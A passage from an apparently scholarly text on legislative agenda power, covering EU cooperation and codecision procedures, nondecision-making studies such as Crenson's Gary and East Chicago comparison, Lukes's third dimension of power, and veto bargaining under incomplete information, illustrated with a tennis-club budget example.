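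The Single European Act of 1987 brought qualified majority voting into regular use. Tsebelis describes the change as replacing many veto players with a single collective one, and credits it with the hundreds of laws that completed the single market within five years. The Act also introduced the cooperation procedure, which gave the Parliament its first real part in lawmaking.

Under this procedure, the Council first agreed on a text, called its common position. The Parliament could then approve, reject or amend it. If the Parliament rejected the text, the Council could still pass the law, but only unanimously. If the Parliament amended the text and the Commission accepted the amendment, the Council could adopt the amended version by qualified majority but could change it only unanimously. Tsebelis (1994), in *The Power of the European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter*, argued that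 earlier scholars had underestimated this power, which made the Parliament's version easier for the Council to accept than to change.

Suppose the default is 10, and the Parliament and the Commission would both like 100. Passing the law takes the votes of five of the seven governments, which must include the government at 40. That government prefers anything up to 70 to the default, so the Parliament amends the law to 70. Several governments would rather have 50, but they can't substitute it because the government at 80 won't agree. The five governments from 40 to 80 pass the Parliament's version, outvoting the other two.

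The power depends on three conditions. The Commission has to take up the amendment, an absolute majority of the Parliament has to vote for it, and it has to give a qualified majority something better than the governments could obtain unanimously. If the least integrationist government stood at 20 instead of 10, all seven governments would accept anything up to 30. The government at 40 would then compare the amendment with 30 instead of 10, and would accept nothing above 50.

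### The exchange of 1993

In November 1993, the Maastricht Treaty introduced another procedure, codecision, for much of the Union's legislation. If the Council did not accept all the Parliament's amendments, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from both sides had six weeks to agree on a joint text. If the committee failed, the Council could confirm its common position, with or without some of the Parliament's amendments. That text became law unless an absolute majority of the Parliament voted it down, and no government or group of governments could override that vote.

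The Parliament had swapped a power that depended on the Commission for an unconditional veto. Most observers thought it had gained, but Tsebelis and Garrett argued that it had often lost, because the Council now made the last offer. In the example, the governments might settle on a text between 40 and 60, which no qualified majority among them would want to replace. The Parliament could refuse it, but the policy would then stay at 10, 90 points from what the Parliament wants. It would therefore accept 50, or even 40, although it could have had 70 under cooperation.

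Tsebelis and Garrett write that "veto power simply enables the Parliament to reject the options it does not like". Like Livy's tribunes, the Parliament wanted to move away from the default, not to protect it. Tsebelis and Garrett limit the claim to cases where the Parliament and the Commission are both more integrationist than every government, and where the governments differ.

Peter Moser and Christophe Crombez replied in 1996 that the Parliament had never had much power to propose. *Examining the EU Legislative Process* (König and Pöter, 2001) sets out the reasoning. The Commission writes the original draft, and an amendment gets the easier vote only if the Commission accepts it. If the Commission would accept 70, it could have written 70 at the start. On this view, the Parliament can set the agenda only if it knows something the Commission does not, or if preferences change along the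 way. Under cooperation it had a weak veto that a unanimous Council could override, and codecision made that veto strong. In 1997, Roger Scully also argued that the exchange was good for the Parliament.

The objection is strongest when the Commission can foresee every later move. It is weaker if the Commission doesn't learn what the governments will accept until it sees their common position, because an amendment can then be based on information the Commission lacked when it wrote the original draft.

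Crombez (1999), in *Institutional Reform and Codecision in the European Union*, also disputed the account of codecision. In his model, the Commission's original proposal goes to a final vote if the Council and the Parliament can't agree on a joint text. The Commission therefore chooses the policy it likes best among those that meet two conditions. The Parliament and a qualified majority of governments must both prefer the policy to the default, and there must be no alternative that they both prefer to it. In the example, policies from 40 to 70 meet both conditions, and a Commission at 100 picks 70. The exchange leaves the Parliament as well off as it was under cooperation.

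Much of the disagreement is therefore about whose text is put to the last vote. The Parliament's official account supports Tsebelis and Garrett, since it describes the Council confirming its common position. But the Council could usually change the Commission's draft only unanimously or with the Commission's agreement. When the governments were divided, their common position might therefore be close to the Commission's draft, as Crombez assumed.

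### How the Parliament used its veto

Before theorists had settled the matter, the Parliament adopted an internal rule, Rule 78, for cases in which conciliation failed. It would first ask for the Council's text to be withdrawn. If the Council and the Commission refused, the Parliament would put the text to a vote, intending to defeat it.

The Parliament carried out this threat in July 1994, when it rejected a law on voice telephony, although on paper it was the kind of threat that the chair of the tennis club could not make credible. Fontaine, Imbeni and Verde i Aldea (1999), the three vice-presidents who led the Parliament's delegations, explain in their review, *Activity Report*, that the main dispute was about committees that oversee how the Commission carries out laws, which the Parliament wanted to be able to scrutinize. They write that until this vote the Council had not realized how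 profoundly codecision had changed the balance between the two institutions. When conciliation failed again in 1998, over a law on transferable securities, the Council did not bring its text back.

The Parliament seldom needed to use its veto. Between November 1993 and April 1999, the Parliament and the Council completed 165 codecision procedures. They convened the conciliation committee in 66 of these, and it failed to reach agreement in only 3. In 1995 the full Parliament also rejected, partly on ethical grounds, a biotechnology law that its own negotiators had agreed to. Maurer (1999), in *(Co-)Governing after Maastricht*, a study for the Parliament, concluded that the right to force the Council into conciliation and to reject its text had given the Parliament real bargaining power over the substance of laws.

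Both accounts come from the Parliament or from work it published, and we can't tell from 63 agreements who gave way. Still, the episode shows a weakness in the argument that the Parliament had lost out. Making the last offer helps the Council most if the Parliament treats each law separately and accepts any improvement. By showing that it would refuse, the Parliament made it risky for the Council to rely on that advantage.

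The Amsterdam Treaty, in force from May 1999, ended the Council's power to make a last offer. If the conciliation committee fails to agree, the proposed law now lapses. Tsebelis and Garrett thought the member governments had corrected a mistake. They considered the Parliament the Council's equal from then on, and expected the two to split the difference between what each wanted.

Crombez thought the reform might do the opposite of what its drafters intended. The Commission's proposal no longer served as a fallback, so the Commission became irrelevant in the final bargaining and deadlock became more likely. He concluded that the Parliament might even end up with policies farther from those it preferred. The example shows one way this could happen. In his model of the old rules, if the talks broke down, the Commission's proposal of 70 would still be voted on. Under the new rules, a breakdown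 leaves the default of 10, which the Parliament dislikes more than any of the governments do.

Bernard Steunenberg had reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1998 with a model in which the Parliament makes the proposals in the conciliation committee. Crombez points out that the result depends on that assumption. The treaty does not specify who makes the first or last offer in the committee, so modelers have to assume an answer, and their assumption largely determines who gains in the model.

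Both camps agree that the Commission lost power. Garrett and Tsebelis (2000) add that the reform strengthened the default, as veto player theory would suggest. A law now needed a qualified majority in the Council and an absolute majority of all the Parliament's members. Since many members are often absent, the second requirement in practice means more than a simple majority of those voting.

### What the counts of amendments showed

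The obvious test is to count how many of the Parliament's amendments became law under each procedure. Tsebelis, Jensen and colleagues (2001), in *Legislative Procedures in the European Union*, traced the history of about 5,000 of them. Tsebelis and Garrett report that the Council accepted a larger share under codecision than under cooperation, as the defenders of the veto had expected.

Of the amendments the Commission supported, 83 percent ended up in the law under cooperation and 73 percent under codecision. Of those it opposed, the figures imply that about 12 percent got through under cooperation and 33 percent under codecision. The Parliament had become much less dependent on the Commission. It could win more often without the Commission's support, though it may have lost some of the advantage of having that support.

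That loss is uncertain. Tsebelis and Garrett also report no difference between the two procedures in how often amendments succeed, once they control for the Commission's support. This is hard to reconcile with a gap of 10 points, although they note that the percentages varied greatly over time. They find support for their theory in the fact that amendments backed by the Commission did better under cooperation than all amendments did under codecision. But this compares the easier cases under one procedure with a mixture of easy and hard cases under the other. They acknowledge that their prediction remains untested, because a proper test would have to exclude the laws on which the Council was expected to be unanimous.

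Accepted amendments are also as hard to interpret as the chair's signature on a budget, and some are only technical. König and Pöter point out that amendment statistics show neither the default nor what each side wanted.

They tried to supply what was missing for four proposals made under the cooperation procedure, on subcontracting, pregnant workers, working hours and free movement. They split the proposals into 78 issues and used the minutes of the Council's working groups and the official opinions of the Commission and the Parliament to record where those two institutions and each of the 12 governments stood on every issue, along with the default and the result.

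The Parliament and the Commission held identical positions on 83 percent of the issues, which supports Tsebelis and Garrett's view that the two were allies. König and Pöter calculated that the Parliament could have set the agenda on 27 of the 78 issues and used its veto on only 2. They concluded that a stronger veto was unlikely to help a parliament that wanted more integration, because it would rarely have reason to defend the default.

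The outcomes fit both theories less well. When König and Pöter combined the issues in each proposal into two broad dimensions, the conditions for a successful amendment by the Parliament were never met, and the results were often close to what all the governments could accept. Issue by issue, Tsebelis and Garrett's model predicted 71 percent of the results correctly, and the rival models of Steunenberg, Crombez and Moser predicted 72 or 73 percent. Most of these correct predictions were on issues where the theories agreed, for example because a government whose vote was needed preferred the default. On the 27 issues where the Parliament could have set the agenda, the predictions were right 13 times.

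The study covers only four proposals, all about work and residence, and the governments' recorded positions may have been bargaining positions. It still gives some reason to doubt that the Parliament gave up much in 1993. The Parliament had been able to propose only on some issues, and even on those, the governments' habit of seeking consensus limited how it could use that power. In *Bicameral Conflict Resolution in the European Union* (2007), König, Lindberg and colleagues wrote that scholars commonly agreed the Parliament had gained power under codecision, though they still considered the effect of the conciliation committee unclear.

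## Keeping matters off the agenda

The 78 issues that König and Pöter traced through the Council's minutes all came from laws the Commission had chosen to draft. If the Commission had drafted nothing on a subject, the minutes would have shown no positions, amendments or votes on it. Any study that counts proposals and refusals misses such subjects. Political scientists began a long dispute about this problem in the 1960s, while arguing over who runs American cities.

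### What the New Haven study left out

Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) followed decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl roughly measured a person's influence by how often they started an important policy over others' opposition, started one that nobody opposed, or vetoed someone else's. As Baldwin explains in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, the most influential people differed from one issue area to the next. Dahl concluded that no single elite governed the city.

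In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz objected that Dahl's test covers only matters that have already come up. They argued that people also exercise power when they uphold values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues out of public debate, and called this the second face of power. Sociologists had usually found a small ruling group, often by asking residents who had a reputation for power. Stone (2006) describes the article as a third way because it criticized Dahl without defending the sociologists' method.

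One of Bachrach and Baratz's examples was the Citizens Action Commission, a group of prominent residents that advised Mayor Richard Lee on redevelopment. The commission neither started proposals nor vetoed any of Lee's, and Dahl took this as a sign that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might be so powerful "that Lee ventured nothing it would find worth quarreling with". Dahl himself had noted Lee's skill at guessing what the commission would support. The absence of vetoes is consistent with the commission having either almost no power or a great deal of it. Similarly, a president may never have to veto a bill because Congress drafts bills with his objections in mind.

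Other evidence supports Dahl's reading of the commission. Wolfinger, who had watched Lee's administration at first hand, points out in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971) that Dahl had plenty of other data showing that business did not dominate redevelopment. He also points out that by the early 1960s people in New Haven thought the mayor controlled the commission. Bachrach and Baratz were probably wrong about this body, but they were right that its record of never objecting could not settle the question.

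### Grievances that nobody raises

Bachrach and Baratz (1963) defined the idea more exactly in *Decisions and Nondecisions*. They borrowed the phrase *mobilization of bias* from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who argued that every way of organizing politics makes some conflicts easy to raise and others hard. *Nondecision-making* occurs when a community's dominant values, accepted rules and existing power relations, or the force behind them, stop a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. This is different from deciding not to act, as a council does when it votes down a new school. It would be nondecision-making if those values, rules or power relations kept the council from ever hearing that the old school was overcrowded.

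Their case is Springdale, a rural American town that Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman had studied in the 1950s. The town's school administrators had serious grievances, but they knew that rural values prevailed there, that few of the town's leaders were professionals like themselves, and that the town traditionally settled all its business by unanimous vote. They decided to keep quiet, and nobody else ever made a decision about their complaints.

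The unanimity rule gave each voter a veto, so one objector could have stopped anything the administrators proposed. The administrators had reason to expect defeat, and perhaps resentment, so raising the matter may have looked worse to them than saying nothing. A list of the town's votes would show only agreement, because it would leave out matters that were never raised.

Wolfinger points to another part of the same town study, in which Springdale's Community Club pressed the village board to act. When a measure gathered enough support, the board gave way because it feared that the measure's backers would run candidates against it. Here the officials were the ones who anticipated trouble and adjusted. The case shows that people drop matters because of what they expect others to do, but not that the same people always benefit.

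### Gary and East Chicago

If nobody raised a matter in one town, a researcher can look for a similar town where somebody did. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson compared Gary and East Chicago, two neighboring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed an ordinance to control air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962.

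Crenson starts his explanation with who owned the mills. U.S. Steel had founded Gary and dominated its economy, and the city had a strong party organization. East Chicago had several steel companies and no comparably strong party when it passed its ordinance. Crenson argued that Gary's leaders expected the company to object, so they did not raise the matter. The company hardly had to do anything. One activist remembered executives who would agree that the pollution was terrible and then take no side, which left campaigners without an opponent to fight. Gary finally passed an ordinance, partly because the state or federal government might otherwise have stepped in, but its drafters still took into account what the company would probably want.

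East Chicago suggests what Gary might have done without a single dominant employer. If the comparison is sound, the 13 years between the two cities' ordinances measure how long that employer's dominance delayed action in Gary, which a list of Gary's decisions would not show. But the cities also differed in their political parties, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Crenson therefore added survey evidence from 51 cities and found that pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

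In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) admired the ingenuity of Crenson's study but objected that its cities had become "little more than statistical artifacts". He argued that inaction is evidence about power in a community only if someone can show that it was intentional. A correlation between industry's reputation and official silence does not show that anyone intended the silence.

Testimony can sometimes show how a matter was kept off the agenda. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018) quotes a man named Weigand, who worked in the industrial area around Gary in about 1970. Sometimes, he said, a company only had to call a councilman or city hall and mention that it could move its operation, and pollution rules would go unenforced. A particular person makes such a call on a particular date, even if no public record mentions it. Crenson described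 a different situation in Gary, where officials gave way to a company that had made no threat.

### The dispute over evidence

Bachrach and Baratz had foreseen the objection that nobody can observe an event that does not happen. They answered in 1963 that, although a nondecision is invisible, researchers can identify the latent issue and the bias that works against it, and then study how the bias affects the issue.

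Richard Merelman challenged the evidence for this in a 1968 article, in which he called Bachrach and Baratz "neo-elitists". Wolfinger made the fullest case against them in a 1971 article, arguing that research on nondecisions rests on unrealistic assumptions about politics and needs data that researchers often cannot get. Bachrach and Baratz had conceded that asking the people involved would help little, since those people might be unaware of what had happened or want to hide it.

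Wolfinger's most damaging point is that the data would not support a conclusion about power even if researchers could collect them, because people keep quiet for many reasons. The economist Mancur Olson had shown that a person may sensibly stay out of a campaign because one more participant would hardly change the result. In Seattle, an earlier study had found that most of the leading figures in the city's supposed business elite favored a proposed law against compulsory union membership but were afraid to support it publicly, and the proposal lost. If silence were a sign of domination, it would follow that someone was dominating these business leaders.

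In a 1970 book on Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz also broadened the definition of a nondecision to a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge, open or latent, to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger remarked that by this standard a decision-maker makes a nondecision every time he wins. Bachrach and Baratz counted the main business association's support for racial integration as a nondecision because, they argued, it kept middle-class and militant Black residents divided.

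Debnam attributed the trouble to confusing covert control with the mobilization of bias. Covert control means that somebody deliberately keeps a matter from coming up, whereas a mobilization of bias may have no author and may even work against the people in charge. The executive who telephones city hall is exercising covert control. Springdale's habit of voting unanimously may be a mobilization of bias, since a custom can silence people without anyone intending it.

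In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, Bachrach and Baratz (1975) accused Debnam of contradicting himself by claiming both that ordinary studies of decisions could detect acts that keep matters off the agenda and that these acts were nonevents that nobody could observe. More broadly, they argued that in a reasonably stable political system, most power belongs to those who shape or reinforce the norms, precedents and institutions behind decisions, rather than to those who make decisions or set agendas. Studies of decision-making take those norms, precedents and institutions as given. They conceded that their own idea of interests might be too narrow for places with no sign of dissent, even in private.

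This reply defends the importance of the subject better than it answers the request for evidence. It places power further back in the process, with people whose effect on any particular issue is even harder to trace. Yet the two sides were closer than their tone suggests. In a rejoinder to another critic, Wolfinger agreed that researchers who look only at open conflict miss many exercises of power. The two sides still disagreed about whether anyone could attribute an issue's absence to a particular person, which is much easier when the rules name a gatekeeper.

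### A gate with a known keeper

Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay's *Gatekeeping and Monopoly Power of Committees* (1983) models a legislative committee that decides whether a bill on some subject reaches the full chamber. The committee's decision depends on what it expects the chamber to do with the bill. If the chamber can amend the bill freely, the committee has to compare the default with the chamber's favorite policy, because the chamber will amend any draft to match that policy.

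The table below compares this power with the others in the tennis club dispute. The treasurer still wants 80 percent of the surplus for the courts and the chair wants 50. In the second column, the chair raises the matter and settles it alone. In the third, the treasurer can keep the item off the agenda, but if he allows it on, the chair writes the budget and he has no further say. In the fourth, she writes the budget and he can reject the finished version. In the last, he makes her a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

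| Default | Chair decides alone | Treasurer controls only whether it comes up | Treasurer can refuse the chair's text | Treasurer makes the only offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| 60 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 90 | 50 | 90 | 70 | 80 |

At a default of 10 or 30, the treasurer prefers 50 to the default, so he opens the gate and the chair gets the 50 she wants. Control of the gate gains him nothing. At a default of 60, he keeps the gate shut and keeps the 10 points he would otherwise lose. A pure gatekeeper can therefore protect a default he prefers to the chair's proposal, but he cannot improve the proposal itself.

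If the default is 90, the treasurer keeps the item off the agenda, even though he and the chair would both prefer 80. If he let it come up, the chair would set the share at 50, which is 30 points from the treasurer's ideal, while 90 is only 10 points from it. Denzau and Mackay distinguished committees that look ahead in this way from committees that do not. A treasurer who didn't look ahead would put 80 on the agenda, and the chair would change it to 50.

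The chair might promise to leave 80 alone, but once the item was open she would have every reason to break her word. A right to refuse her finished text would solve the problem. She would then write 70, because he would accept anything from 70 to 90. That would leave him as well off as at 90 and her 20 points better off. In every other row, the two rights give the same result.

In *Gatekeeping* (2006), Crombez, Tim Groseclose and Keith Krehbiel argued that true gatekeeping rights are rare and hard to justify. The row for 90 shows one reason they are hard to justify. A club could instead let the treasurer veto the final budget, which would protect him just as well and sometimes leave the chair better off. Real gatekeepers can also usually be bypassed. In the US House of Representatives, a majority of members can sign a *discharge petition* to bring a bill to the floor when a committee will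 not release it. In 1988, Colorado's voters went further and amended the state constitution to give every bill sent to a legislative committee the opportunity for a vote there.

A committee can still keep bills off the agenda when members have a way to bypass it. Members who sign a discharge petition defy committee chairs and party leaders whose help they may need later, and most petitions fail to gain signatures from a majority. Under the formal rules, the House as a whole controls its agenda, and Crombez and his co-authors are right to distinguish this from a committee whose decision is final. In practice, the committee's control depends on how much members stand to lose by overruling it.

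Sarah Anzia and Molly Jackman's *Legislative Organization and the Second Face of Power* (2013) tests this across the American states using the *roll rate*, which measures how often the majority party is "rolled." A majority party is rolled when most of its members vote against a bill that passes anyway, with votes from the minority and some of the majority's own members. This should happen rarely where the majority's leaders can stop such a bill before it comes to a vote, and more often where the rules don't let them.

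State legislatures differ in whether committees may sit on bills and in who controls the calendar for floor votes. Anzia and Jackman compared roll rates across chambers and found that majorities were rolled less often where the rules gave gatekeeping power to their committees and leaders. Their method answers part of Wolfinger's complaint because it estimates that power from the unwelcome bills that pass despite it, which doesn't require a list of the bills that were blocked.

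It still has limits. Legislatures mostly choose their own rules, and a united party may be both more likely to adopt strict gatekeeping and less likely to be outvoted even without it. A roll also requires somebody to have introduced a bill, so Springdale's school administrators would not have appeared in the data.

Gatekeeping is a veto that its holder uses before a proposal exists. A treasurer who alone may propose budgets can therefore block change by proposing nothing, which political scientists call negative agenda power, and steer it by choosing what to propose, which they call positive agenda power. In the table, gatekeeping alone keeps the share at 60, but only the power to make the offer raises it from 10 to 80.

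The chair can veto a budget only at the last step, by refusing to sign what the treasurer offers, so her veto can't get her a budget he withholds. At a default of 60, a stronger veto would not help her. She needs a right to raise the matter herself, like the one Hume gave to ten senators or five counties in his perfect commonwealth. The usual contrast between proposing and blocking understates the proposer's position, because a proposer who can't be bypassed also holds a veto.

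### Shaping what people want

In all these models, the chair wants 50 and the treasurer has to work around that preference. But suppose he has spent years telling her that members care only about the courts, and she now wants 80 herself. She signs his budget gladly and has no grievance to suppress. A test that compares the outcome with her wishes would show that she got exactly what she wanted.

Dahl had looked at who wins open conflicts, and Bachrach and Baratz had added conflicts that people keep off the agenda. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes added a third dimension of power, which prevents conflicts from arising by influencing what people believe and want in ways that work against their interests. He argued that this was the most effective kind of power. His claim requires someone to say what those interests are, and he insisted that evidence could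 support or refute hypotheses about them.

Hayward and Lukes (2012), in *Nobody to Shoot?*, accept that the third dimension of power usually cannot be observed directly. A researcher has to infer that, without the influence, people would have thought and acted differently, in line with their "real" interests. This inference requires a claim about causes and a claim about what is good for the people concerned. Critics attacked the second claim as arrogant because it allows an observer to tell contented people that they are mistaken about their own lives.

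Lukes relied on Crenson's study because it seemed safe to claim that people would rather not breathe poison, whether or not they say so. But he had to assume that cleaner air would not put them out of work, and Baldwin objects that this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter". The trade-off was real in the 1970s, when U.S. Steel shut a complex of ten old furnaces in Gary, saying it could not curb the fumes at that time. Time reported that 2,500 employees could lose their jobs in a city where unemployment was already near 15 percent. A steelworker who kept quiet about the smoke may therefore have understood his interests well.

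In the 2005 second edition of his book, Lukes conceded that he had been wrong to treat people as having a single interest, because everyone has several and they conflict. He also dropped the requirement that power always harm the person subject to it, since teachers and parents influence people for their own good. Both changes make the theory more plausible but harder to apply, because an observer now has to decide which of a person's competing interests the influence has hurt and how much weight the person ought to give that interest.

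Other explanations compete with the claim about causes. James Scott, who studied slavery, serfdom and caste, argued in 1990 that subordinate people commonly pretend to accept their position and voice their dissent where their masters cannot hear. Springdale's school administrators fit this account, because they knew what they wanted and judged it unwise to say so. Jon Elster described how people can scale down their wishes to match what seems feasible. The powerful may encourage this, but it can also happen without their effort.

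Lukes suggested looking at what people do when others' power over them weakens. He pointed to members of India's lowest castes who converted to other religions or pressed for higher status when they had the chance. Such behavior is good evidence that they had not simply been content when they were quiet. It is weaker evidence that anyone had shaped their desires, since Scott would expect the same behavior from people who had always wanted change and were waiting until it was safe to act.

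Lukes and Clarissa Hayward also disagree about whether this kind of power must be held by someone. Their example is older American cities, where poor and Black residents have worse housing choices than others. Lukes would speak of power only where some person or group could have made a difference by acting otherwise. This includes a landlord who discriminates, or an official who neglects a problem he could fix, even if he means no harm. Hayward would also include the combined effect of many buyers, lenders and planners, none of whom controls the result, because people made those arrangements and can often change them. Her view covers more of what limits people's choices, but Lukes's is more useful for the narrower task of deciding which party controls a joint decision, because it requires identifying who could have acted otherwise.

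The most direct proof would come from comparing people exposed to an influence with similar people who were not. Researchers can set up this comparison for a brief exposure, as in experiments in which AI drafts shift users' opinions, but they cannot randomly assign people to grow up in a company town.

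## What the proposer knows about the vetoer

So far, the treasurer of the tennis club has known exactly what the chair wants. Suppose instead that he knows only that her ideal share for the courts is either 30 or 50 percent, and he thinks the two are equally likely. The default is now 0 percent, and he wants the share to be as high as possible, up to 100 percent.

A chair whose ideal is 30 will sign anything up to 60, and one whose ideal is 50 will sign anything up to 100. If the treasurer offers 60, the chair signs either way. If he offers 100, she signs only if her ideal is 50, so he gets 100 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages 50. He therefore offers 60.

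An offer of 60 is a very good result for a chair whose ideal is 50, because it leaves her 10 points from her ideal, while refusing would leave her 50 points away. If the treasurer found out that her ideal was 50, he would offer 100, and she would be no better off than at the default. Her veto is the same in both cases, so her 40-point gain comes from the treasurer not knowing her ideal. A chair whose ideal is 30 gains nothing from secrecy, because 60 is as far from her ideal as 0. Knowing the chair's ideal would raise the treasurer's average outcome from 60 to 80.

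How much the secret protects her depends on how likely she is to be at 50 rather than 30. Cameron and McCarty give a general condition for when a proposer should gamble, and in this case the treasurer should offer 100 if the chance of a chair at 50 exceeds 60 percent. A chair at 30 then refuses, although both of them would have preferred a share of, say, 40 to nothing. Such refusals never happen when each side knows the other's wishes, so on this account a refusal is better evidence that the proposer didn't know the vetoer's wishes than that the vetoer is strong. Refusals become more likely as the expected distance between the two sides grows.

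A proposer may also provoke a veto on purpose. In a model by Groseclose and McCarty, Congress knows what the president wants but voters do not, and Congress sends him a bill he is sure to veto so that he looks extreme. If vetoes came from congressional misjudgment, they should surprise people in Washington. Gilmour checked newspaper coverage and found that reporters had predicted most of them. At least in American politics, then, many vetoes probably happen because voters, rather than the proposer, don't know what the president wants.

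### Threats that cost nothing

The treasurer could ask the chair what she wants, but a chair at 50 would answer 30. Matthews showed in *Veto Threats* (1989) that talk can still help if some possible vetoers are close enough to the proposer. In his model, the vetoer first makes a statement that doesn't bind her or directly affect her payoff, and the proposer then makes a single offer.

Suppose the chair's ideal could also be 90, and all three values are equally likely. If she says nothing, the treasurer offers 100, which chairs at 50 and 90 sign, for an average of 67. If she speaks first, a chair at 90 says she will go along with him, because she prefers 100 to 60. Chairs at 30 and 50 threaten a veto, though the chair at 50 is bluffing, since she would sign 100 if he insisted. After a threat, the treasurer is back in the original example and offers 60. His average rises to 73, a chair at 50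 gains 40 points, and nobody loses.

The treasurer can't learn more than this from talk. If each chair named her true ideal, he would offer 60 to a chair at 30 and 100 to a chair at 50, so the chair at 50 would start claiming to be at 30. Cameron and McCarty explain that the most informative outcome has only two messages, a threat and a promise to cooperate. But if the third chair were at 75 instead of 90, she would prefer 60 to 100, so she would threaten as well, and the treasurer would learn nothing.

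A threat works in Matthews's model because the treasurer can't tell whether the chair means it. Her announcement had no effect in the earlier case, where he knew her ideal. Cameron and several co-authors tested the model's predictions on veto threats from Truman to Clinton and found strong support. Evans and Ng found the same with fuller data on Clinton and George W. Bush, and also found signs that some threats were aimed at voters.

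### Offering a choice

A proposer who is unsure what the vetoer will accept can offer her several options and let her pick. Suppose the chair's ideal is either 30 or 55, with a 70 percent chance of 55. The treasurer could offer 60, which always passes, or 100, which passes 70 percent of the time and gives him an average of 70. He can do better by offering a choice between 10 and 100. A chair at 30 takes 10, which she prefers to nothing. A chair at 55 is 45 points from both options, so she is indifferent, and if she picks 100, he averages 73.

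Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, work out the best menu when the vetoer's ideal could lie anywhere along a range. They look for the best result a proposer could get under any procedure without side payments. They assume that he can commit to the menu and will not make another offer later. He is either risk-neutral or risk-averse, and the vetoer's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the outcome's distance from her ideal.

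The best menu depends mainly on which ideals are more likely. Suppose the treasurer could offer every share from 0 to 100 but considers removing those between 40 and 60. Chairs with ideals from 40 to 50 would then choose 40, and those with ideals from 50 to 60 would choose 60. If lower ideals are more common than higher ones, he loses more from the first group than he gains from the second, so he should keep the full menu. The same reasoning applies to any other gap, so when the likelihood of an ideal falls steadily from 0 to 100, the best menu contains everything between the default and the proposer's own ideal. Kartik and colleagues call this *full delegation*, and it gives every vetoer whose ideal is in that range exactly what she wants.

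If higher ideals are more common and the proposer is risk-neutral, the argument reverses and he offers only 100. If the likelihood of an ideal rises to a single peak and then falls, a risk-neutral proposer does best with a menu that runs from some minimum up to his own ideal, though the minimum may be so high that only his ideal is left. A proposer who fears a veto more sets a lower minimum, and a sufficiently cautious one offers everything.

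The table below shows the difference that knowledge makes. Ideals near 0 are the most likely, and their likelihood falls linearly to zero at 100. The treasurer cares only about the average share.

| What the treasurer does | Average outcome | Outcome for a chair at 20 | Outcome for a chair at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes his best single offer, 67, without knowing her ideal | 30 | 0, after refusing | 67 |
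| Offers every share from 0 to 100, without knowing her ideal | 33 | 20 | 40 |
| Learns her ideal, then makes a single offer | 58 | 40 | 80 |

In all three rows, the proposer makes an offer and the chair may refuse it. Letting her choose raises his average by about 4 points, and learning what she wants raises it by another 25. Once he knows her ideal, every chair whose ideal is below 50 ends up no better off than if she had refused. Full knowledge of the vetoer shifts control of the outcome to the proposer, even though neither side's formal rights change.

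A generous menu can therefore be a sign of the proposer's ignorance. If the treasurer offers the chair a full list of shares because he can't predict her answer, an outside observer who sees her pick her favorite might wrongly conclude that he deferred to her. Kartik and colleagues calculate the best menu for a proposer whose estimate of the vetoer's ideal centers on 45. As his uncertainty shrinks to zero, the lowest option on the menu rises to 90, the offer he would make if he knew her ideal was 45.

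The menu also shrinks when the vetoer is more likely to agree with the proposer. This is the opposite of a familiar finding about delegation, that a superior gives more freedom to subordinates who share her aims. She delegates to benefit from what they know about the job. The treasurer offers a choice because he fears a refusal, so he has less reason to offer one to a chair who probably agrees with him. A menu may serve both purposes, so we can't tell from its length alone why the proposer offered it.

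Kartik and colleagues apply the model to a salesperson who earns a higher commission on better products and decides which ones to show. If wealthier customers are more likely to want the best products, the salesperson shows them fewer. They also apply it to American criminal trials, where a jury can often convict a defendant of a lesser offense included in the one charged, such as manslaughter in a murder case. A prosecutor who greatly fears an acquittal wants the jury to have the whole range of offenses to choose from. One who expects a severe jury would rather charge murder alone, so that the jury's only alternative is acquittal.

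Their political example is less convincing as evidence about ignorance. In 2007, Congress passed a bill to fund the war in Iraq that set a deadline of April 2008 for withdrawing troops. President Bush vetoed it, and Congress could not override him. It then replaced the deadline with vague measures of progress that gave him more discretion. Congress was giving an opponent more freedom in return for his signature, but it did so after his veto, when it knew more about what he would refuse. Kartik and colleagues note that a proper test would have to separate discretion given to avoid a veto from discretion given to use the executive's expertise.

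### Trying again after a refusal

The advantage of a menu depends on the treasurer's promise not to come back with another offer. If he knew the chair's ideal outcome, he wouldn't need the promise. Primo proved in 2002 that a proposer who knows what the vetoer wants makes the same offer, and gets the same result, however many offers he is allowed to make.

When the treasurer doesn't know the chair's ideal, the chance of another round gives her a reason to refuse offers she would otherwise sign. Suppose he knows only that her ideal is 30 or 55, and he opens with 100. If her ideal is 55, signing leaves her 45 points from it. If she refuses, he may conclude that her ideal is 30 and lower his offer to 60, which is only 5 points from what she wants. By the reasoning that Cameron and McCarty use for two offers, she will sign 100 only if a refusal has at least an 80 percent chance of ending the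 talks.

Political scientists call this kind of refusal a strategic veto. The president turns down a bill that he prefers to current law because he hopes to get a better one. If presidents do this, Congress should make concessions when it passes a vetoed bill again, and vetoes of important bills should become rarer at the end of a session, when little time is left for another offer. Cameron found substantial support for both predictions in the postwar record.

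*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) removes the limit on the number of offers. Economists had long studied a similar problem in sales, where the *Coase conjecture*, named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that a seller who can always cut the price later has almost no power over patient buyers. The buyers expect the price to fall, so they wait, and the seller ends up charging what the least eager buyer would pay.

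The treasurer can have the same problem. He starts high and comes down quickly after each refusal, and the chair knows he will. Ali and colleagues show that this can happen in equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior. When delay matters little to either side, the proposer does about as well as if he had offered every option from the start. If ideals can lie anywhere from 0 to 100, a patient chair gets almost exactly what she wants, and the treasurer's sole right to make proposals gains him very little.

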